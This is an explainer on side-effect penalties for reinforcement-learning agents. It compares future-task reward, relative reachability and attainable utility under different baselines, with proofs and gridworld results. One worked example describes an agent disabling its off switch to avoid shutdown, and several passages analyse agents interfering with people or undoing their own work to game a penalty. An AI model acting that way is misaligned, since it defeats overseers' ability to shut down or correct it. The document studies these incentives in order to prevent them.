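With γ at 0.9 and both tasks equally likely, the brackets come to 0.95 for staying and 0.5 for following the baseline. Staying only delays the second task by a step, whereas moving on makes the first task impossible, so nearly any F gives the agent an incentive to interfere. With γ at 0.99, a probability of about 1 per cent for the first task is enough.

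### The reference agent

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary *reference agent* that has followed the baseline policy all along. The calculation goes as follows:

1. After T steps on the current task, the agent is in state s_T. Run the baseline policy from the start for the same number of steps, which leads to the baseline state s′_T.
2. Draw a later task i from F.
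3. Imagine two agents setting out for the goal g_i, one from s_T and the other from s′_T, each using the best policy for that task.
4. If one arrives first, it waits there. The reward of 1 comes only when both have arrived.

Neither journey takes place. Both are hypothetical, and they serve only to calculate the bonus. The value of later task i now depends on two states:

V_i(s, s′) = E[γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(s′))]

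The exponent is the larger of the two step counts because the faster agent has to wait for the slower one. The rest of the bonus, including β, D(s) and F, stays the same.

In Sushi, the reference agent has done nothing, so the person has eaten the dish. The reference agent can never complete a task that needs the dish, so its step count for that task is infinite. The real agent therefore gets no reward for the task, whether or not it saves the dish.

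The two-state example changes in the same way. After the first step the reference agent is in state 1 and can't return to state 0, so the first task is worth 0 under either policy. The second task is worth 1 to an agent that has moved to state 1 and γ to one that stayed in state 0. With γ at 0.9 and equal probabilities, following the baseline still scores 0.5 in the brackets, but staying now scores 0.45 instead of 0.95.

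The repair also removes any reward for making later tasks easier. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested a version of the plain bonus, without a reference agent, in a simulated kitchen where the next task was to bake cookies. The agent took one extra step to turn on the oven, which saved two steps later. Preheating would have earned no bonus under the repair, because a reference agent that did nothing would have left the oven cold.

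The assumption of an unknown later task leads, on its own, to the plain bonus, and an agent that only wanted to do well on that task would be right to save the sushi. The reference agent comes from a separate requirement that the agent shouldn't interfere. Rohin Shah, summarising the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, called it "a somewhat more principled underpinning to impact measures". "Somewhat" is about right, because the assumption about later tasks explains why the agent should preserve options but not why it should let other people use them up.

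Krakovna and colleagues justify the extra requirement by arguing that the agent isn't responsible for any bad outcomes of the default course of action. The agent didn't cause those outcomes, so they aren't side effects of its behaviour. The researchers assume that the designer supplies the baseline policy, and they leave the question of how to choose it to later work.

### Why the baseline policy is now optimal

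The paper proves two propositions about the repaired bonus. Proposition 1 is that the formula with the larger step count is the value of the two-agent task. This value must be 1 when both agents are at the goal, and otherwise must equal γ times the best value available after the next step.

Both are easy to check in a deterministic environment. If both agents are at the goal, both counts are 0 and γ^0 = 1. Otherwise, let m be the larger count. One step later, each agent that is still travelling is a step closer and any agent that has arrived is still waiting, so the larger count is m − 1. Multiplying γ^(m − 1) by γ gives γ^m, as required. In a random environment the formula may not hold, because the best policy for reaching a goal alone may take risks that are not worthwhile for an agent that will have to wait anyway.

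In the deterministic case, γ raised to the larger count equals the smaller of V_i(s) and V_i(s′). The agent gets credit for a later task only up to the level the default would have allowed, so the repaired bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

Proposition 2 is that the repaired bonus creates no interference incentive in a deterministic environment. Take any policy π, and let s_T and s′_T be the states that π and the baseline policy reach after T steps. Then

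W_π(s_0) = Σ γ^T (1 − γ) β Σ F(i) γ^max(N_i(s_T), N_i(s′_T))

where the first sum runs over steps and the second over later tasks. The larger of two counts is at least as large as either of them, so

max(N_i(s_T), N_i(s′_T)) ≥ N_i(s′_T)

Since γ is below 1, a larger exponent gives a smaller number. Replacing the larger count with N_i(s′_T) can therefore only increase each term:

W_π(s_0) ≤ Σ γ^T (1 − γ) β Σ F(i) γ^N_i(s′_T)

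An agent that follows the baseline policy earns exactly the right-hand side, because it is always in the same state as the reference agent and the two counts are equal. So W_π(s_0) ≤ W_π′(s_0) for every policy π, and the baseline policy is optimal when there is no task.

The argument depends on the baseline state s′_T being the same whatever the agent does. If the agent could change s′_T, it might earn more reward by making the comparison more favorable.

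The proof also weights every step by 1 − γ, so it covers only tasks that never reach a terminal state. When a task does end, D(s) jumps to 1, which matters if the environment is changing. Suppose an agent can end its task while the dish is still on the belt. Most of its bonus then comes from a state in which both agents can still reach the dish, and it may score higher than an agent that does nothing while the person eats. The proposition doesn't rule out this incentive to hurry, even though the agent never touches the sushi.

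The definition of interference is also incomplete, because it requires only that no policy score higher than the default when there is no task. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that this doesn't settle how the bonus should rank the other policies, and an agent with a task will nearly always follow one of those. Krakovna agreed that this matters and said of the definition, "it's not the final answer". A constant bonus would satisfy the definition, since every policy would earn the same amount, but it wouldn't protect anything.

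### Results in five gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward in five small gridworlds in 2020. Sushi tests for interference, and the other four test for side effects. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest route to the goal. Box is the box-pushing world from the earlier experiments. The two Soko-coin worlds contain two or three boxes and the same number of coins. The agent has to collect all the coins, which is faster if it pushes boxes where it can't retrieve them. The coins vanish when the agent takes them, so it can't finish without doing something irreversible.

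The researchers compared agents that had no bonus, agents that had a reversibility reward, and agents that had the future-task reward, with or without the reference agent. Each future-task agent estimated its bonus from a sample of 10 later tasks. It learned from its own experience what happens when it does nothing. If it had never tried doing nothing in a state, it assumed that the state would stay the same.

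The agents calculated the values V_i in two ways. The exact agents stored them for each pair of states, which needs a lot of memory. The approximate agents used a neural network that estimates how easily the agent can get from a given state to a given goal. Exact agents had to earn the full task reward at the chosen β, while approximate agents had to earn at least 90 per cent of it.

The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode over the last 1,000 episodes of training. Results are averaged over 10 random seeds (training runs with different random numbers) for exact agents and 50 for approximate agents.

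| Bonus | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future-task, no reference agent, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future-task, reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future-task, no reference agent, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
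| Future-task, reference agent, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact future-task agent with a reference agent is the only one that avoids every problem in the worlds where it could run. The reversibility agent does not break the vase, because it can reach the goal there without doing anything irreversible, but it fails in Box and Soko-coin, where it loses its bonus whatever it does. The future-task agent collects the coins and still goes around the boxes. This is some evidence against the worry about scarce eggs, since the agent used up what its task required and preserved the rest.

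The reversibility agent's zero interference in Sushi is misleading. The belt moves whatever the agent does, so the agent can never return to the exact starting state. Its bonus is therefore always 0, which gives it no reason to do anything, including interfere. Krakovna called this an artefact of the gridworld.

In Sushi, the reference agent cuts interference from 1 to 0 for exact agents and from 0.64 to 0.05 for approximate ones. It makes no clear difference in the other four worlds, presumably because nothing there changes unless the agent changes it. So all the experimental support for the repair comes from Sushi, a single deterministic gridworld.

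The approximate agents matter more for using the method elsewhere. One reviewer objected that the method needs the best policy for every possible goal, and that a designer who had those policies would hardly need help with side effects. The neural network weakens this objection because it learns rough values for many goals from the agent's experience. Also, a designer could know how to reach every state without knowing which states people want.

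But the approximation gets worse as the worlds get more complicated. It caused 88 per cent fewer side effects than an agent without a bonus in Vase, 78 per cent fewer in Box, about 73 per cent fewer with two boxes and coins, and 65 per cent fewer with three. Only the last world was too large for the exact method. The reason for using a network is to handle larger worlds, so the trend is not encouraging, although four small worlds are too few to show how far it would continue.

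The NeurIPS reviewers were initially concerned that the paper by Krakovna and colleagues used gridworlds and simple rewards and assumed determinism, but they accepted it after the authors responded and proposed changes. When Krakovna spoke on AXRP in May 2021, nobody had yet run what she considered the basic tests of impact measures in more realistic environments, such as checking whether an agent crossing a room full of vases will go around them.

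## How the three measures relate when the environment is deterministic

Algebra can settle whether the three measures are the same formula, at least when the environment is deterministic. The experiments can't settle this, because an agent can take the same route through a gridworld under two different formulas. The three measures are easiest to compare in the same notation.

### The value-difference form

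In their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues define a family of deviation measures that they call *value-difference measures*:

d(s; s′) = Σ w_x · f(V_x(s′) − V_x(s))

The sum runs over "sources of value" x, which are things the agent could do more or less well, such as reaching a certain state or pursuing a certain reward function. V_x(s′) and V_x(s) are how well it could do from the baseline state and the current state, so the difference V_x(s′) − V_x(s) is positive when the agent has lost some of that ability. The *summary function*, f, turns the difference into a penalty, and w_x is the source's weight in the total.

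| Part | Relative reachability | Attainable utility | Future-task reward, with reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of value | Every state g | Every auxiliary reward function r | Every possible later task i |
| Value V_x(s) | R(s; g) | V_r(s) | R(s; g_i) |
| Weight w_x | 1 divided by the number of states | 1 divided by the number of reward functions | F(i), the probability of the task |
| Summary function f | Losses only | Losses and gains | Losses only |

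The last column needs a proof because the future-task reward is a bonus that depends on the larger of two step counts and doesn't look like a sum of differences. The proof below works only in deterministic environments.

Unreachability also fits the form. The only source of value is reaching the baseline state, which has a value of 1 for an agent already there, so the difference is 1 − R(s; s′). *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes it as close to attainable utility with a single reward function, except that the function changes whenever the baseline does. Because the sum has only one term, once the agent has broken one vase and can't get back to the baseline, breaking more vases adds no further penalty.

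A designer can change the summary function without changing the rest of the measure. Krakovna and colleagues ran relative reachability and attainable utility with both versions of f, so whether a measure counts gains doesn't depend on whether it is based on reward functions or states. Turner and colleagues similarly expected relative reachability to pass all five of their gridworlds if it used the summary function and baseline of attainable utility preservation, though they hadn't tested that combination. They were therefore attributing their method's better results to parts that either measure could use.

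The weights are harder to compare because they depend on the version of attainable utility. The table gives the version that Krakovna and colleagues use, which divides by the number of reward functions. The original penalty divides by the total reward the agent could collect after doing nothing, and Naiff and Goel put that total into w_x. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes this divisor as a "state-dependent normalization". The divisor is small when the agent could collect little reward, so a loss of the same size brings a larger penalty than it would for an agent that could collect more.

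The divisor also depends on an arbitrary choice. In the earlier crate example, the penalty was 4 and the divisor was 10 + 6 + 4 = 20, a ratio of 0.2. Suppose the designer adds a constant to every auxiliary reward, so that each of the three figures goes up by 10. The best policy for each function stays the same and the penalty is still 4, but the divisor is now 50 and the ratio is 0.08. Turner and colleagues prove that if the designer instead divided by the penalty for some mild action, adding the constant would not change the ratio. Reachability doesn't have this problem because it always runs from 0 to 1.

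### When attainable utility reduces to relative reachability

Relative reachability is a special case of attainable utility under three conditions. Each state must have its own auxiliary reward function, which gives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. The agent must be able to collect each reward only once. The summary function must count only losses.

Under these conditions, V_r(s) is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps to the state, which is the definition of reachability. There are as many reward functions as states, so the weights are also equal, and the two formulas are identical term by term.

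The discounted reward equals reachability only if the agent collects the reward once. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the state g is two steps away, so its reachability is 0.81. If the agent can stay in g and the reward gives it 1 for every step it spends there, it collects 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + ... = 8.1. This total is ten times the reachability, and the factor is the same for every state, so multiplying the rewards by 1 − γ corrects it. Krakovna and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the softer version of reachability that they designed for large environments.

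The proof assumes that an agent can stay in g once it arrives. Some states last only a moment, such as a dish being on a particular square of a moving belt. An agent that can pass through such a state once, two steps from now, would collect 0.081 from the rescaled reward, although the reachability is still 0.81. The rescaled version would therefore give fleeting states a tenth of the weight of lasting ones. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this when they state the special case by assuming that the agent can't reach the state again in the same episode.

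When Turner and colleagues compared their own method with relative reachability, they used state rewards of this kind and capped the learned values at 1. It matters when the cap is applied. If it is applied at every update, the value at g stops at 1, the value one step away is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the value two steps away is 0.81, as it should be. Capping only the final values would reduce an uncapped value of 8.1 to 1 and erase the difference between near and distant states.

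Relative reachability is a special case of attainable utility, but the reverse isn't true, because relative reachability can't represent goals that earn reward along the way. The main experiments on attainable utility also didn't meet the conditions for the special case, since their 30 random reward functions gave every state some reward. The penalty in those experiments was therefore related to relative reachability but not equivalent to it.

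### From the larger step count to relative reachability

The link between relative reachability and the future-task reward is tighter. In a deterministic environment, the best route from one state to another takes a fixed number of steps. Let N be the number from the current state s to a goal g, and N′ the number from the baseline state s′. The repaired bonus, in which the faster agent waits for the slower one, gives this goal a value of γ^max(N, N′). As noted earlier, this equals the smaller of the two separate values:

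γ^max(N, N′) = min(γ^N, γ^N′) = min(R(s; g), R(s′; g))

The smaller of two numbers is equal to either one of them minus whatever it has in excess of the other. Therefore

min(R(s; g), R(s′; g)) = R(s′; g) − max(R(s′; g) − R(s; g), 0)

If g has become harder to reach, the subtraction reduces R(s′; g) to R(s; g). Otherwise, the last term is zero and R(s′; g) does not change.

That last term is also the contribution of g to relative reachability. Averaging both sides over all states, with equal weights, gives

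average future-task value = average baseline reachability − relative reachability

So rewarding an agent with the future-task value is the same as giving it a certain reward for the baseline and subtracting the relative reachability penalty.

The equal weights come from the assumption that every state is equally likely to be the later goal. The identity also holds for any other distribution F if relative reachability gives state g the weight F(g). Krakovna and colleagues suggested using human feedback to learn the state weights in one paper and the distribution of future tasks in the other, and in a deterministic environment these suggestions are the same.

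Naiff and Goel rewrite the future-task reward as a penalty by splitting γ^max(N, N′) into γ^N′ and γ^max(N − N′, 0). The second factor depends only on the delay the agent has caused, and the first acts as a weight on it, so the same delay is penalized less when the goal was further away by default. With γ at 0.9, the penalty for a one-step delay is 0.09 if the goal was one step away by default, but only about 0.035 if it was ten steps away. Relative reachability weights delays in the same way, since R(s′; g) − R(s; g) gives the same two figures.

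The algebra would also work for reward functions that give reward at intermediate steps. These have no single step count, so the description of two agents waiting for each other has no obvious meaning, but a designer could define the bonus as the smaller of V_r(s) and V_r(s′). By the same two lines of algebra, the bonus would then equal the attainable utility of the baseline minus an attainable utility penalty that counts only losses. All three measures can therefore share one formula, but only if the designer stops counting gains in attainable utility and accepts a future-task reward that no longer comes from an actual later task.

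Krakovna said on AXRP that it was "reassuring" to start from a sequence of tasks and end up with something so close to the existing proposals. The match is some reassurance, but it depends on the rule that the faster agent waits. Another rule would also have protected the sushi-eater. It would reward the agent in full for any later task that the reference agent could complete, and give nothing for the others. Under this rule, an agent at one end of a corridor of three squares, with no task and a default of staying put, would have a reason to move, because the average reachability of the three squares is 0.903 from the end and 0.933 from the middle. The waiting rule removes this incentive by lowering the middle square's average to 0.87. The requirement that the default be optimal therefore rules out one natural alternative, but it doesn't show that waiting is the only rule that works.

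### An example with a vase and a shortcut

A small example, which doesn't come from any of the papers, illustrates the identity. A room has three places, left, middle and right, and a vase stands on a shortcut from left to right. There are five states. In L, M and R, the vase is intact and the agent is on the left, in the middle or on the right. In Lb and Rb, the vase is broken and the agent is on the left or the right.

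The agent can go back and forth between L and M, between M and R, and between Lb and Rb. It can also take the shortcut from L to Rb, which permanently breaks the vase. The baseline is staying at L, and γ is 0.9.

| Goal | Reachability from L (baseline) | From R | Loss at R | From Rb | Loss at Rb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0 | 1 |
| M | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| R | 0.81 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
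| Lb | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.154 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rb | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.171 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.884 | 0.819 | 0.103 | 0.38 | 0.542 |

Averaging each loss column gives the relative reachability penalty, which is 0.103 for an agent that has walked round to R and 0.542 for one that has taken the shortcut to Rb.

The future-task value uses the smaller reachability for each goal. For an agent at R, the smaller values are 0.81, 0.9, 0.81, 0.656 and 0.729, which average 0.781. For an agent at Rb, they are 0, 0, 0, 0.81 and 0.9, which average 0.342. The identity gives the same results, with 0.884 − 0.103 = 0.781 for R and 0.884 − 0.542 = 0.342 for Rb.

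The penalty at R isn't zero, although the agent has broken nothing. The agent is now two steps from where it started and further from both states with a broken vase, and discounting penalises it for these reversible moves. More than 60 per cent of the penalty is for making it slower to go and break the vase, because the uniform average includes states nobody wants. The total is small compared with the penalty for the shortcut.

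Counting gains as well as losses raises the penalties, because each move brings some states closer. The penalty rises by 0.038 at both R and Rb, to 0.141 and 0.580, and by chance it also rises by 0.038 at M and Lb. In this room, then, the absolute version raises the penalty for leaving L but doesn't change how the other states rank. It also no longer matches the future-task value, which has no term for gains.

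### What still differs

An agent receives its bonus or penalty at many steps, and the identity covers just one step. Rohin Shah compared the complete rewards and found two remaining differences. The future-task reward includes the average baseline reachability, which relative reachability doesn't, and the two rewards give different weight to steps before the task ends.

If the baseline is the starting state, the leftover baseline term is constant. Its weights add up to 1 however long the task takes, so every policy receives the same amount, 0.884β in the room with the vase. If the baseline is the state that would have resulted had the agent never acted, the term can change over time, but the agent can't influence its value at any given step. Shah therefore treats the term as harmless in both cases. The one exception is the incentive, described earlier, to finish a task while the sushi is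 still on the belt.

The term is harmful with a *stepwise* baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. That state depends on the agent's earlier actions, so the agent can improve its own baseline.

Suppose a dish is on a belt, and a person will eat it if the agent does nothing for one step. If the agent pushes the dish aside, it stays there until the agent puts it back. The three states are dish on the belt, dish aside and dish eaten, and γ is again 0.9. After the first step, the stepwise baseline is "eaten" whatever the agent did. An agent that did nothing has a future-task value of 0.333 at every step, because it can reach only one of the three states. An agent that pushed the dish aside has a future-task value of 0.27 at first. From the next step on, doing nothing leaves the dish aside, so the baseline is also "aside"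 and the agent's value is 0.903 at every step.

With the weights of the future-task reward, the steps after the start add up to 0.756β for the agent that took the dish and 0.3β for the agent that left it alone, so the agent has a strong incentive to interfere. Relative reachability with the same stepwise baseline gives a penalty of 0.063 when the agent pushes the dish aside and no penalty after that. It gives no penalty for leaving the dish alone. Relative reachability has no leftover term, so the agent gains nothing by improving its baseline. The same is true of attainable utility, which used the stepwise baseline in its original version.

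A reviewer of the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues noted that the stepwise baseline doesn't fit the future-task framework, because the framework requires a baseline policy that doesn't depend on what the agent does. The theory therefore excludes this combination, but a designer could still use it, and doing so would look like a minor change of settings.

The other difference is the weight of the penalty before the task is finished. Relative reachability has a weight of β at every step. The future-task reward has a weight of (1 − γ)β until the task ends and β at the end. To compare them, suppose that a finished agent stays in its final state forever and that the final reward or penalty is spread over the steps it spends there. The future-task reward then has a weight of (1 − γ)β throughout, while the weight of relative reachability drops from β to (1 − γ)β when the agent finishes. This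 drop gives the agent an additional reason to finish sooner.

This can reverse an agent's choice between two ways of doing a task. Suppose the slow way causes a loss of 0.1 at the first step and takes ten steps, while the fast way causes a loss of 0.3 at the first step and is then complete. With γ = 0.9, the relative reachability penalties add up to 0.586β for the slow way and 0.27β for the fast way, so the fast way is penalised less despite causing three times the loss. The future-task reward is reduced by 0.09β for the slow way and 0.27β for the fast way, so the way with the smaller loss comes out ahead. Krakovna and colleagues' claim that the two methods create the same incentives is therefore right about the deviation measure but not about the complete rewards as the two papers define them.

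Giving relative reachability the same weights as the future-task reward would remove this difference, which hardly matters in the room with the vase. Suppose the agent earns 1 for reaching the right-hand side, where its task ends. The shortcut is then worth 0.9 and the walk through the middle 0.81. The next table gives the range of β for which the agent takes the walk. If β is smaller, the agent breaks the vase, and if it is larger, the agent stays at L.

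| Measure | Lowest β for the walk | Highest β for the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Future-task reward | 0.23 | 9.2 |
| Relative reachability | 0.25 | 6.1 |
| Relative reachability, gains also counted | 0.28 | 4.1 |

For any β between 0.28 and 4.1, all three produce the same behaviour. A designer who tried several weights and looked only at the agent's route would probably think they were the same method. The future-task reward has the widest range of β because its penalty for the step in the middle of the room is so small.

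### When chance plays a part

The derivation of the identity assumed that each journey takes a fixed number of steps. If the number is random, reachability is the average of γ^N, and the future-task value is the average of γ^max(N, N′), which is the smaller of γ^N and γ^N′. The average of the smaller of two quantities can be lower than the smaller of their averages, so the identity can fail.

Suppose the only later task is to get upstairs by lift. The lift takes one step or three, with equal probability, and γ is 0.9. The agent can leave the lift alone, which is the default, or hold it at the agent's floor, so that its own journey will certainly take one step. The reference agent has left the lift alone.

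If the real agent does the same, both agents face the same odds, but each has its own luck. Both journeys take one step with probability 1/4, and otherwise at least one of them takes three. The future-task value is

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.729 = 0.772

If the real agent holds the lift, only the reference agent's luck matters:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.729 = 0.815

The agent gains by holding the lift, even though it has no task and someone else may need the lift. The relative reachability penalty is 0 whether or not the agent holds the lift, because the reachability of upstairs is 0.815 by default and 0.9 if the agent holds it, so neither choice reduces reachability below the default.

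The proof that the baseline policy is optimal fails in this example because it requires two agents in the same state to take the same number of steps, and here they may not. An agent that follows the baseline policy loses value only because chance events turned out differently for the imaginary agent it is compared with.

Chance affects relative reachability too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and, 10 per cent of the time, knocks over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the person in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase in the other 90 per cent. Suppose the only later task needs the vase and there is no discounting. If the baseline is an independent run of the same random process, then even when the agent does nothing, there is a 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 probability that the vase is broken in its own room but intact in the baseline. Relative reachability then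 penalizes the agent as if it had caused the loss. The agent can avoid this penalty by stopping the person.

| Behaviour | Future-task value, separate chance | Future-task value, same chance | Relative reachability, separate chance | Relative reachability, same chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Stop the visitor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

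In every row, the future-task value and relative reachability for the same kind of chance add up to 0.9, the probability that the vase survives by default. The identity holds here because the random outcome is settled before the comparison begins, and both measures reward interference equally. In the lift example, the outcome is still unsettled at that point, and only the future-task reward goes wrong.

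The "same chance" columns use the remedy Krakovna and colleagues propose. A simulated environment produces its random events from a *seed*, a number that fixes all of them in advance. If the baseline runs with the agent's seed, the visitor knocks over the vase in both rooms or in neither. Krakovna and colleagues refine their definition of interference to require that the baseline policy be optimal for each seed, not just on average. Fixing the seed makes the environment deterministic, so the original proof applies. The remedy also works for the lift, where both journeys take one step or both take three, and the agent scores 0.815 whether or not it holds the lift.

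The hypothetical agents may know the outcomes of chance events in advance. Suppose a goal is behind one of two doors, chosen at random, and a wrong choice is final. If the agent has to guess, the goal's reachability is 1/2, ignoring discounting. If the best policy is calculated separately for each random seed, it always opens the right door, and the reachability is 1. A designer would have to fix the chance events for the comparison without revealing them to the agents.

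A larger difficulty is that a real room has no random seed. To apply the remedy there, an agent would need to know whether a particular visitor would have knocked over the vase on that particular occasion if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues write that it is unclear how to do this outside simulations, and Krakovna called the proposal "not very satisfying" on the AXRP podcast.

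## The comparison state, which option preservation does not fix

To tell whether options have been lost, an agent needs a state to compare the present with. Suppose a vase will fall off the end of a conveyor belt and break, but an agent lifts it off first. Compared with the moment the agent arrived, no options have been lost, because the vase was intact then too. Compared with a world in which the agent never acted, the agent has gained every option that needs this vase, and it now takes longer to reach any state in which the vase is broken. Relative reachability, attainable utility and the future-task value can each be calculated with either comparison, and the goal of preserving options gives no reason to prefer one comparison to the other.

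### Three baselines

The *starting-state baseline* is the state of the environment when the agent began. It works well if the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause. Turner and colleagues point out that these include even the movement of a clock's hands. The penalty gives the agent a reason to prevent such changes, for instance by taking sushi off a conveyor belt before anyone can eat it.

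The *never-acted baseline* is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But this baseline causes a different problem when the agent's task is to save the vase on the belt. The vase breaks in the world where the agent never acted, so the agent receives a penalty at every step while the vase is intact. Its best strategy is to lift the vase off the belt, collect the reward, and then put the vase back so that it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

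Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise baseline*, which replaces only the latest action with doing nothing. Under this baseline, the agent is penalized once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward. From the next step on, the intact vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The penalty for doing nothing is always zero. Tong and colleagues chose this baseline for the same reasons in their 2025 study of the boy and the water vat.

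Turner and colleagues read each baseline as an assumption about how the environment came to suit people:

| Baseline | What already suits people | Bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state the agent finds on arrival | Stopping changes that others make |
| Never acted | The processes under way when the agent arrives | Undoing the task after collecting the reward |
| Stepwise | Processes that keep adjusting to what the agent does | Letting delayed damage happen once it has become the default |

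A toy example in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates how much the first assumption leaves out. In its gridworld, people have improved the environment before an agent becomes available, and they would keep improving it without one. The paper calls the value people get if nobody deploys the agent *baseline value*. Here it is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the state the agent finds and 3.7 from later improvements.

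An agent that froze everything on arrival would give up the 3.7. Marklund and colleagues measure catastrophe on a scale that runs from baseline value down to *orthogonal value*, the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Orthogonal value is 0 in this example, so freezing the environment would take people 47 per cent of the way from baseline to orthogonal value. The figure depends on arbitrary settings, but it shows that an agent can do a lot of harm by keeping things as they are.

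### Results by baseline

Krakovna and colleagues tested each deviation measure with each baseline in Sushi and in a world with a vase on a belt. In the vase world, the agent earned a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasted 20 steps. The only failures were in Sushi with the starting-state baseline and in the vase world with the never-acted baseline.

| Measure | Sushi, starting-state baseline | Vase on belt, never-acted baseline |
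|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Pass | Fail |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Fail | Fail |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses and gains | Fail | Fail |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Fail | Mixed |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses and gains | Fail | Fail |

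Unreachability passes Sushi only because of the same artefact as the reversibility reward. In the last column, measures without discounting pass because an agent that has saved the vase can still put it back and let it break, so it has lost no options and has nothing to offset. With discounting, the agent gets a small penalty for being further from a broken vase, which is enough to make it put the vase back because the task is finished and moving carries no penalty.

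Turner and colleagues ran similar tests with different baselines for attainable utility. Their Offset world again has the vase on the belt, with a reward of 1 for rescuing it. In Interference, the agent can block a pallet on its way to a person.

| Penalty | Baseline | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility | Starting state | Pass | Fail |
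| Attainable utility | Never acted | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Never acted | Fail | Pass |

Relative reachability and attainable utility get the same results with the same baseline, so the results in these two worlds are better evidence about baselines than about measures of option loss. The agent without a penalty also passed both tests. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, such an agent scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 with the vase, where 1 is the best score. A penalty with the wrong baseline can therefore make an agent behave worse than no penalty.

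The stepwise baseline passes every test in these worlds, but the worlds test for interference and offsetting, the two faults it is designed to avoid. None of them tests whether an agent will prevent damage that it has already set in motion.

### Delayed effects and rollouts

In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline misses such damage altogether. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. The vase is still intact, and the agent could still take it off, so it has lost almost nothing. Two steps later the vase breaks, but the agent is never penalized for this, because by then the vase would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on its latest step.

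The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a prediction of the states that would follow if the agent did nothing from now on. Krakovna and colleagues make one rollout from the current state and another from the baseline state. They then replace each value V_x(s) with a weighted average along the rollout,

RV_x(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^k · V_x(s_k)

where s_k is the state after k steps of doing nothing from s. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the only source of value is the vase, worth 1 while the agent can still save it and 0 once it has broken. With the vase on the belt, the rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. If the agent had left the vase alone, the rollout value would be 1. The penalty for putting it on the belt is therefore 0.81 instead of 0.

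An option-based measure needs rollouts mainly for damage that the agent could still prevent. Krakovna and colleagues also give the example of a vase dropped from a high-rise building. But an agent that can't catch the vase loses nearly every option involving an intact vase as soon as it lets go, and the penalty reflects this immediately.

Turner and colleagues show how large the error can be without a rollout. In their example, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second. Disabling the switch immediately therefore seems to gain only one step's reward, so the penalty is 1. Comparing that action with being shut down instead gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 when γ is 0.996.

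In their experiments, Turner and colleagues compared the two rollouts only at the ninth time step. This is easy to compute but misses anything that happens later. Lindner and colleagues also object that a rollout assumes the agent will stop acting after its current action. In the rollout, a robot that jumps can't prepare for its landing, so a harmless jump may look like a fall. They suggest predicting what the agent would really do next, for example by using its current policy.

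### The door example

Rollouts also have a gap, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a trip to the store. The agent has to open the front door to leave the house. If it doesn't close the door, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the rollout. Closing the door afterwards doesn't remove this penalty. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so walking away adds no further penalty. The agent therefore leaves the door open, because closing it takes an extra step and, if the measure counts gains as well as losses, brings a second penalty for saving the vase.

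The never-acted baseline is a house where the door is shut and the vase is intact. If the vase broke, the agent would be penalized at every later step, so it has a reason to close the door.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, 2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more dangerous version. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, then keeps its speed by default. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the agent accelerates, the measure penalizes it for the predicted collision. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to brake.

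These are worked examples rather than experiments, and none of the five gridworlds in the future-task paper includes the door. The examples need little testing, though, because the failure follows directly from the definition of the baseline.

### The disagreement over offsetting

Closing the door is also offsetting, because the agent undoes an effect of its own earlier action. Turner and colleagues prefer the stepwise baseline because it removes every incentive to offset. Krakovna and colleagues also favoured it in their work on relative reachability, but in the future-task paper they recommend the never-acted baseline because of cases like the door. Using the stepwise baseline with the future-task reward would cause another problem, since the leftover baseline term would reward the agent for improving the comparison state.

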